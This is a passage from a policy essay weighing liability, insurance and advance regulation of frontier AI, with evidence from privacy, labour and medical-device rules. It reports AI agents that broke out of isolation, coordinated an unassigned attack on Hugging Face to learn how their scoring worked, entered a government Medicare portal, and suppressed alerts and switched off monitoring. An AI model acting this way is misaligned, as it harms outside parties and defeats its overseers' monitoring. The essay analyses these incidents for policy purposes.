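Voluntary evaluators may still be useful before then. They can discover things that a company would prefer not to publish, and if they are free to report these findings, customers, employees and legislators can act on them.

### What the promises reveal about incentives

No unregulated developer can be compared with a regulated one that is otherwise identical. All the leading US companies faced lawsuits, worried employees, journalists and the prospect of new laws while they made these decisions, so the pauses of 2026 could reflect conscience, self-interest or a wish to avoid stricter rules. If the threat of regulation was part of the reason, the pauses are poor evidence that regulation is unnecessary.

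Four of the five cases in the table followed an incident or a worrying test result, so the companies responded when danger became visible. This contradicts the simplest version of the economic argument, in which a developer ignores all harm to others. It fits a developer that bears part of the harm itself, for example through its reputation, and learns about the rest too late.

The competitor clauses and Anthropic's new policy are better evidence, because in them the companies describe their own incentives. They say they will accept more expensive safeguards if their rivals do too. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes Altman saying that the whole field will have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Firms in an assurance game would behave this way. But a company could also be using its rivals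 as an excuse for what it wanted to do anyway, and we cannot tell which is true from public statements. A law that bound every developer would remove the excuse in either case.

Coordination alone might still leave standards too low. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he sees limited value in a race to match them. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than any company has offered. If they are right, a law requiring the industry's best current practices would close only part of the gap between private and public interest. If the danger is smaller than they think, that law might be enough, and it would place little burden on the leading companies because they already do much of what it would require.

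OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning continues, but a document written by the developer can repeat the developer's mistakes. For example, outsiders learned that OpenAI's monitoring had been off only after the model had escaped and the company had disclosed it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to each kind of company and publicly verifiable. A legal duty to disclose which safeguards are running, with inspectors who can check, would address the failure at OpenAI even if legislators never agreed on how fast AI should advance.

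## Incidents in which outsiders bore the cost

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test that OpenAI was running. The test measured how well the agents, models that use software tools with little human direction, could exploit weaknesses in programs. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran the test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The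 agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway.

OpenAI decided how to isolate the agents and how closely to watch them. It also stood to gain from the test, which would show what its models could do. The public had an interest in the result too, since governments can't judge dangerous abilities that nobody measures. But a law that requires more such tests could lead to more accidents like this one, unless it also sets standards for containing the tests.

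Much of the harm fell on Hugging Face and its customers. The company said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the agents also used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on four other services. METR studied the agents' behaviour rather than the damage, so it did not estimate the cost of the time Hugging Face spent tracing and repairing the break-in.

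No US law required OpenAI to get approval for the test or to let an outsider check that the agents were isolated. Hacking laws mostly target intentional break-ins, so they fit poorly when nobody at OpenAI intended one. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, but it would have to prove its losses.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs entered non-public parts of a government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the government agree there is no evidence that the model reached patients' records. OpenAI says the model saw combined health statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote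 files to a government server, but investigators had not confirmed this as of September.

OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier training and tests after the Hugging Face attack. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company told the government on 10 September in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. OpenAI later said it should have shared its early findings sooner. Someone read the email the next day, but the agency responsible for the website did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

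The email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for about 58 of those days and investigated it for about 26. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within three days of discovering it, Australia would have learned of it about three weeks earlier. Only better monitoring could have shortened the roughly two months before discovery.

Here too OpenAI chose the safeguards and stood to gain from a more capable model, while Australian agencies had to find out what had happened to their systems. The known damage was small. The government said it would investigate whether the breach had broken the law, so even afterwards it was unclear whether any existing rule applied. The delay also shows a weakness of liability, because a victim who doesn't know about an intrusion can't sue over it. The government learned of this one only because the company responsible chose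 to write to it.

### A cautious release that made work for others

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows that even a careful decision can burden outsiders. Insurance Times reports that on 7 April 2026 the company announced it would not release the model to the general public. It said the model was so good at exploiting software weaknesses that the world first needed a coordinated effort to strengthen its defences. Selected organisations could use it to find flaws before attackers did.

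After a flaw is found, the software's maintainers have to confirm the report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. In a hypothetical case where a model finds 4,000 flaws in a month and each fix takes five hours, the fixes would take one person about ten years of full-time work, so a small team of maintainers would fall far behind.

The flaws existed before anyone reported them, and everyone who uses the software benefits when maintainers fix them. Anthropic also gave up sales by holding the model back. But it could decide how fast to produce reports, while the maintainers, some of them volunteers, had to find time to handle them. Liability would not help much, because reporting a flaw is lawful and useful. Nor would a power to block releases, because Anthropic had already restricted this one. Money and staff for repairs would help more, whether they came from developers, governments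 or the large companies that depend on the software.

### Whether existing law is enough

Critics of advance regulation, such as Sacks, argue that developers already answer to the courts. Liability has the advantage of being less intrusive. It lets the company, which knows its models best, choose the cheapest precaution, and a company whose product harms nobody owes nothing. It can also cover dangers that legislators didn't foresee. A law written in 2025 might have regulated chatbots in detail without mentioning test agents that attack another company, whereas a general duty of care would cover both. And if a court makes a mistake, the defendant can appeal, while a mistaken statute burdens every developer until legislators change it.

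On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, testing how far existing law reaches. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety, violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. Courts have long applied this doctrine to harms such as river pollution, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger the public in a similar way. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

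*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This is close to the economic argument.

Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of the two OpenAI entities he has sued. Xinhua reports his claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted each user OpenAI had misled, a million users would bring the total to $5 billion. The deterrent therefore depends on how the court counts violations, which OpenAI could not have known when it designed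 the test.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Other developers have disclosed incidents of their own, which gives the first point some support. But if the problem is industry-wide, that is also a reason to prefer a rule for every developer over a lawsuit against one company.

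At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to people who used its chatbots. Florida was the first, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office. Liability works better in these cases than it would in a catastrophe because the victims can be identified, the company keeps records of what its chatbot told them, and it can probably afford to pay.

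### What a court can do before harm occurs

Courts can sometimes act before any damage occurs. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, lets a judge issue an injunction (an order to stop or change a practice) against a company that has only proposed to do something unlawful or unfair. A judge can also grant a temporary injunction while a case continues, after considering how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime.

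On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco, asking the court to freeze development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they want the court to treat several practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI. A day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

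Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws much of its evidence from the companies' own leaders. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly", and cites incidents involving Anthropic's models, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. This evidence may persuade a judge that the danger is real, but it doesn't establish that building the models is illegal. If existing law clearly banned superintelligence, the bill in Congress to ban it would hardly be needed.

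The nonprofits face another obstacle that California does not. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that an unfair practice cost them money or property before they can sue under this law. An organisation can sometimes meet that test by showing that it diverted staff time to deal with the practice. But the test is hard to meet in a suit about a disaster that hasn't happened, and the people such a disaster would harm can't sue yet.

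An injunction binds only the companies in the case. It would not restrain a developer founded the following week, or one in China. Courts can appoint experts and monitors, but a judge has no permanent technical staff to run tests or adjust an order as models improve.

People who say existing law is enough may mean damages or injunctions, and both have problems. Damages come after the harm, so they can prevent a catastrophe only through the threat of having to pay. An injunction is advance regulation by a judge, who has to predict the same dangers as a regulator would, with fewer ways to learn about them.

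### Insurers and the money to pay

Insurance could help liability prevent harm. A company that might have to pay damages buys cover, and the insurer inspects the company and charges more if it is careless. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, gives several examples. Fire insurers founded the association that still writes fire safety codes, and car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests have shaped vehicle design. On this view, private insurers could do much of a regulator's work while competing to do it cheaply.

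Many insurers are now preparing to exclude AI from their policies instead. In 2026 more than 60 asked state regulators for permission to do so, and regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. W.R. Berkley proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers that get permission may not use it, and AIG, which also applied, said it had no current plans to. Most existing policies probably still cover AI, because insurers wrote them before they considered excluding it, but that could change when companies renew them.

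CSIS gives several reasons for the withdrawal. Insurers can't easily see how a customer uses AI. They also have little history for estimating a typical loss, and losses so far range from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for a copyright settlement by Anthropic. And because many customers rely on the same few models, one fault could hit them all at once.

An example with invented figures shows why shared faults matter. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are unrelated, about 100 companies make a claim, and the total is almost always between $70 million and $130 million. If all the companies use the same AI model and can only fail together, the insurer will probably pay nothing, but it has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The average loss is $100 million in both cases. An insurer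 with $150 million in reserve could cover the unrelated losses, but a shared failure would bankrupt it.

Frontier developers face the same shortage of insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its settlement. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not pay the full settlement, and that the company's filing warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. The nonprofits take this to mean that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry, while Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, takes it to mean that there may be no single insurer with enough capacity.

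A developer is still liable for harm that its insurance excludes. A rich developer has to pay for moderate harm itself, and it may be more careful because nobody shares the loss. But no insurer inspects it, and victims of a very large accident can collect no more than the company owns, which is the limit that weakens liability in the economic models. Victims of small companies that use AI are worse off, because a fairly ordinary accident can bankrupt those companies.

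Contracts also shift some of the loss to customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for some copyright and patent claims. A firm that paid $50,000 for a model in that period could recover no more than that if the model's mistake cost it $5 million. Outsiders have not agreed to this limit, so in this respect Hugging Face has a stronger claim than many of OpenAI's customers.

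Yoshua Bengio has proposed making liability insurance compulsory, as it is for nuclear power stations. But private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power without a limit on their losses, so Congress created a federal backstop in 1957. A backstop for AI would leave taxpayers with the largest losses, which developers already have the least reason to consider. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare one but phase it in, and that governments first collect incident data and license independent bodies to check companies' safety claims. Insurers could then set prices with some confidence. But mandatory reporting and outside inspection are forms of advance regulation, so compulsory insurance may need some advance regulation to work, even though it is the less intrusive remedy.

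### How much incidents prove

The incidents that outsiders know about are not a representative sample. California claims that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it admitted to investigators. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old records, and a developer that never looked would appear safer. Counting incidents is therefore a poor way to compare companies. It could also be harmful, because a company that expects punishment for every incident it reports has less reason to search for them.

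Even a detailed investigation depends on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. It also admits that it was somewhat concerned while writing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants outsiders to trace the causes of serious misbehaviour and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take months.

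The harm so far has also been modest. Five datasets and some health statistics are a long way from the catastrophes that worry Bengio and colleagues, and liability could probably deal with losses of that size. But the attack on Hugging Face is evidence about how a larger loss might happen. Hundreds of agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them, on the computers of a company uninvolved in the test, and their developer did not stop them in time. The same failure could have been much worse if the target had been a hospital.

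The table gives a judgement of what four possible rules would have changed, because an incident alone does not show that a particular law would have prevented it.

| Rule | Hugging Face attack | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before public release | Probably nothing, because the agents were in an internal test | Probably nothing, because it happened during training or testing |
| Secure isolation and constant monitoring | Might have prevented it or cut it short | Monitoring might have revealed it in June |
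| Report within three days of discovery | Little, because the attack was already over | Notice about three weeks sooner |
| Full liability for harm | More care, if OpenAI foresaw the danger | Little, because the known damage was small |

The best-known proposal, a power to block the release of dangerous models, would have helped least in these two cases. Rules for training and internal tests would have had a better chance of helping, but they would also have to require monitoring that the agents can't defeat. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. An inspector who only confirmed that a monitor was installed could have missed the problem.

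## What regulation has done to innovation in other industries

Rules that make developers isolate and monitor their AI agents would take staff and time away from new products. Many critics expect the loss of those products to do more harm than the accidents the rules would prevent. Adam Thierer, the R Street Institute analyst who co-wrote the attack on the bill to ban superintelligence, has long argued for permissionless innovation, in which governments deal with harms as they appear. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* applies this idea to AI, arguing that innovation should continue unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm.

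In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer allows an exception, accepting stronger grounds for precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". The exception is much narrower if a harm must meet all five conditions. A 2% chance of an accident that costs $200 billion is not highly probable, but the expected loss is still $4 billion. Requiring high probability would exclude most of the dangers that worry supporters of early rules.

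His main example of excessive caution is nuclear power, which he says precaution has regulated out of existence. That is an exaggeration, since American reactors are still running. There is also no nuclear industry without safety rules to compare them with, so studies that compare firms, products or periods under different rules are better evidence.

### Privacy law and the missing apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data and requires app developers to protect it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. The law applies to anyone who handles the data of people in the EU, so it covers a hobbyist with one app as well as Google.

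Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017 and fell by about a third over the next year. The rate of new releases fell by 47%. Of the 650 German developers the researchers also surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

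Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss probably did little harm. The apps that never appeared matter more, because developers are bad at predicting which ones will succeed. Suppose that 1,000 new apps would include 20 hits. A law that halved the number of new apps might eliminate none of the hits if developers could recognise them in advance, but it would eliminate ten if developers were only guessing. Developers seem to have been closer to guessing, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law reduces consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32%.

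This is good evidence for Thierer's view that officials should be slow to restrict experiments, because nobody knows which experiments will be valuable. But the study has no control group of apps unaffected by GDPR. It mainly compares the market before and after GDPR, so anything else that changed around 2018 could explain part of the fall. New apps also became rarer in Apple's store, which makes a change specific to Google a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a general slowdown. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) criticised the lack of a control group and concluded that the study probably overestimates how many apps GDPR removed.

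The 32% also leaves out any benefit from better privacy. Apps did become less intrusive, although that trend had started earlier. Adding any fall in venture investment to the loss from missing apps would count some of the same loss twice, because investors fund a start-up for the products they expect it to sell.

The closest equivalent for AI would be a law that imposed duties on everyone who builds a product on a language model. A law that covered only frontier developers would leave thousands of small companies free to experiment, provided they could still access the models.

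### Firms that stay small to avoid a rule

Exempting small firms can discourage them from growing, even though it seems to solve this problem. French companies with 50 or more employees have to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. The works council alone must have a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms producing innovations drops sharply just below 50 employees. When firms' export markets grew for reasons outside their control, they usually innovated more, but firms just below that threshold responded much less.

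Using a model of the whole economy, the three economists estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%. Annual growth falls from 1.7% to 1.6%, which would leave the economy about 5% smaller after 50 years. Most of the loss comes from larger firms, which innovate less because the rules make growth less profitable. These estimates depend on the model much more than the drop at the threshold does, and they don't include what employees gain from the rules.

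The rules discouraged only minor improvements. Firms still pursued radical inventions, perhaps because only a big success is worth the burden of crossing the threshold. Labour rules do not have the same effect everywhere, though. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of US states in which stronger employee protection went with more innovation.

AI laws also have thresholds. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the heaviest duties in California's law apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Suppose crossing the revenue line adds $2 million a year in compliance costs. A developer with revenue of $499 million might turn down $2 million of new business to stay below the line, but it would be foolish to turn down $50 million. A threshold this high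 would therefore lead very few companies to limit their growth, unless the duties above it cost far more.

### Lawsuits that stopped the supply of materials

In 1990 Vitek, the leading US maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont instead, because it had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had plenty of money. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Many large suppliers then stopped selling materials to any implant maker, including those that made heart valves and pacemakers.

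*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. The fall affected firms of all sizes and both valuable and minor patents. US firms also fell behind foreign implant makers, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any gain from fewer failures.

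Gans puts the fall at 35% and cites it as a warning that uncertainty about regulation can discourage innovation. But liability caused the fall, and liability is the remedy that Sacks and many other opponents of advance regulation prefer. A federal law created the exemption that helped implant makers recover.

Something similar could happen with AI, which Galasso and Luo mention as a natural setting for the problem. Suppose a frontier developer earns $1 million a year from medical start-ups but thinks that serving them carries a 1% yearly risk of a $500 million judgment. Its expected loss is $5 million a year, so it stops serving them. The start-ups lose access to the model even if their own products are safe.

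Lawsuits against the company that made the product seem to do less damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During major litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, the sued firms were about 40% less likely to submit a new product in the same category to regulators. Their other product categories were unaffected, they filed no fewer patents, and their new product submissions recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

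Liability can even encourage innovation. Galasso and Luo found in earlier work that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors became less interested in safer equipment. The implant suppliers were unusual because they earned little from implants and did not design them. A frontier developer has much more control over its model than DuPont had over a jaw implant, but it may know just as little about how customers use its product.

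### Looser approval for medical devices

Proposals to test AI models before release more closely resemble the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which it sorts into three classes. The riskiest, Class III, generally need approval based on clinical evidence. Most Class II devices need only a finding that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, and most manufacturers of Class I devices only have to register their facilities. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, meeting FDA requirements cost an average of $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II.

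Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared established types of medical device that the FDA moved into a lower, less regulated class with similar devices that stayed in their class or moved later. After a move from Class III to Class II, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 140% to 315%, and the number of companies entering the device market for the first time rose by 600%. A move from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on patents, but it raised the number of first-time entrants by 72% and lowered the price of procedures that used the devices by 32%. Small companies with little experience of regulation increased their innovation most.

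Some of these percentages look dramatic because the starting numbers were tiny. According to Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a typical device type went from about one new product every two years to nearly three a year with the move to Class II. That is still a large effect, and it supports the claim that strict approval keeps useful products off the market.

Devices did not clearly become less safe. Serious harms showed no significant change after the move to Class II, although Fiedler describes those results as mixed and somewhat noisy. Serious harms fell after the move to Class I. Rogers's explanation, which helps the case for liability, is that FDA clearance had given manufacturers some protection from lawsuits, and losing it gave them more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement came mainly from larger firms, which could not escape damages by going bankrupt as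 easily as small ones.

But Rogers studied devices that doctors already understood, and he finds that relaxing the rules too early can increase the risk, because a maker can't prevent failures until people have discovered how the device fails. By that reasoning, approval is most useful for the newest AI models and should become lighter as models age. Frontier models may never reach the stage where lighter rules are safe, though, because developers replace them within months. An agency can also be slow to relax its rules. The FDA took nearly a decade to move soft contact lenses to Class II, and that move later helped produce a patent worth $930 million.

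### When stricter testing helps

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) provides some of the best evidence in favour of testing. It covers coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed artery, from 2004 to 2013. The EU required manufacturers to show that a stent was safe. The United States also required evidence that it was effective, which usually meant a large clinical trial.

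| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents a doctor could choose from, on average | 39 | 11 |
| When stents sold in both markets arrived | First | Ten months later |
| Stents with a published trial | 20% of those sold only in the EU | 85% of those approved |
| Average number of patients in a published trial | 280 | 1,313 |

European doctors therefore had more stents to choose from but knew less about them. When a stent sold in Europe was also going through a US trial, European doctors gradually used it more, and their use of it became steadier. Neither change occurred for stents that were not in US trials. Doctors seem to have learned from the trials which stents to trust, and to have learned almost nothing from ordinary use because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome.

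Grennan and Town estimate that the EU could have made patients and producers 3% to 7% better off by requiring longer trials for stents, even after counting the expense and the delay. The US requirements were close to the best possible. With no testing at all, the market would have shrunk considerably, because doctors would have been afraid of using a bad stent.

The EU also benefited from trials that it did not require. If the United States had lowered its requirements to the European level, Europeans would have been 6.4% worse off. Information from tests is thus a positive externality. A frontier developer that publishes a careful test of its model helps customers in other countries and perhaps its competitors, so it may do less testing than is best for society.

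The study is less informative about harm to strangers. Doctors choose stents for their patients, so good evidence raises demand for a good product. The victims of a cyberattack, however, are rarely the AI developer's customers. Both markets also already had safety rules, so the study measures the value of extra evidence that a product works.

Rules can also change what companies research. Galasso and Luo cite a 1997 study that found environmental standards increased companies' research spending but did not necessarily lead to more patents. They also cite work on three policies that increased the use of existing vaccines, after which clinical trials of new vaccines rose to about two and a half times their previous level, presumably because companies expected more sales. Similarly, a law that required developers to monitor their AI agents would create a market for better monitoring tools.

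### How much of this applies to frontier AI

| Case | Who lost most | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law | Apps with few users, and apps that nobody launched | Duties for everyone who builds AI products |
| French labour rules | Firms just below 50 employees, and larger firms that wanted to grow | Duties that start at a certain size |
| Lawsuits over implants | Implant makers of every size | Developers that refuse to serve risky industries |
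| US device approval | Small firms with little regulatory experience | Tests or licences before release |

Small firms suffered most when each firm had to pay a fixed cost to comply. Few small firms train frontier models, however. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at about $100 million, so a rule for frontier models discourages few newcomers. But each newcomer it does discourage matters more, because the industry has few competitors.

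*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) argues that most of the economic gains from AI will come from using it, so governments should worry more about obstacles to adoption than about rules for frontier developers. The implant case is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because innovation suffered at the companies that depended on the suppliers' materials, not at the suppliers themselves. Likewise, a rule that delays a frontier model also delays the products that other companies would have built on it.

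AI also starts with less scrutiny than medical devices. Brundage (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, notes that outsiders examine AI less rigorously than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. In the stent market, the first tests added more value than further ones. If AI is similar, moderate testing could help a lot even if approval as strict as the FDA's would do more harm than good.

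None of the studies of lost innovation subtracts the full benefit of the rules from the losses. If the thousands of apps missing because of GDPR cost users $10 billion a year, the law is still a success if the privacy it protects is worth $12 billion, but a failure if that privacy is worth $5 billion. People who value privacy differently can therefore accept the same estimate of lost apps and still disagree about the law.

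### What compliance would cost frontier developers

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for frontier developers is from December 2023, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one in 2025 or 2026. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) calculates what developers would have paid to comply with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest version then under negotiation. The estimate covers extra testing by the company's staff, testing by outsiders, technical documentation and a quality management system.

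| Operations used in training | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| About 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Checking makes up a smaller share of the cost of larger models because a model trained with 100 times as much computing costs 33 times as much to build but less than twice as much to check. The Future Society assumes that five extra employees would test the smallest of these models for three months and the largest for a little over five months. The organisation favours strict rules, but it used high San Francisco salaries in its estimate to avoid understating the burden.

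The investment figures assume that a developer buys all its chips, which it can reuse for later models. €1.4 million is about 1.5% of the $100 million estimate for a single training run, about twenty times the share in the table. But a final training run is only part of a developer's research spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of models it released. A law that cost such a company $50 million a year would equal 10% of its spending on final training but 1% of its total spending on research computing.

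Companies would do some of the work that regulation requires anyway. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares company documents with the safety measures in the EU's code of practice, which gives developers a way to comply with the Act. For most of the measures, at least five companies had already described something relevant. A description doesn't prove that a company follows the practice, but it suggests that the code adds less work than its full list of measures would imply. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged that big companies could meet most of the code's heaviest requirements.

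Higher estimates usually concern other businesses. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that compliance with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, but that figure is not about frontier models. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's statistics office expects compliance for a system that the Act classes as high-risk to cost about $600,000 at the start, plus $100,000 a year. The initial sum is 0.6% of the cost of a $100 million training run but 60% of a start-up's $1 million product budget. Each set of rules can add another fixed cost, which is one reason Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, wants a single federal standard instead of 50 state ones.

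A broad rule can also cost more in total than a demanding rule that applies to only a few companies. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* describes an official estimate for proposed California rules that could cover up to 52,326 businesses. Each business would spend about 120 hours on compliance in the first year, at $56.40 an hour. That is less than $7,000 per business but about $354 million in total. By comparison, if ten frontier developers each released five models a year and spent $1.5 million checking each one, the total would be $75 million a year.

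All these estimates leave out delay, which could easily be the largest cost. Suppose that a year's new frontier models are worth $50 billion a year to their users, and that a rule holds them back by a month. Users lose about $4 billion, far more than the testers' salaries. To be worth the delay, the rule has to make a $200 billion disaster about two percentage points less likely. If testers start during training and hold up the release by only a week, half a percentage point is enough.

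## How the first laws on advanced AI have worked

The first American laws on frontier AI require developers to publish and report information but let them release models without permission, so they impose almost none of the delay that critics fear. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. By late 2026 the state was considering much of that bill again.

### The veto of SB 1047

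In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* (Myrow, 2024) described it as an attempt to prevent AI "catastrophes" by making companies test their largest models. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

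The bill, as published on the legislative database LegiPlex, would also have required an outside audit every year from 2026. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that it would have created a new agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee development. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or up to 30% for a repeated violation. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeated one.

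Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. Anthropic concluded, after the bill was amended, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Some opponents worried the bill would hurt developers who publish their models for anyone to use, and others thought only the federal government should regulate such risks.

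Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. He also thought that a law based on size could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His other objection was that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. Later trouble with computing thresholds has supported his doubt about size. His point about settings applies better to hiring software than to a model that can break into a network, because an attacker chooses where to use the model.

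### SB 53 and the laws that followed it

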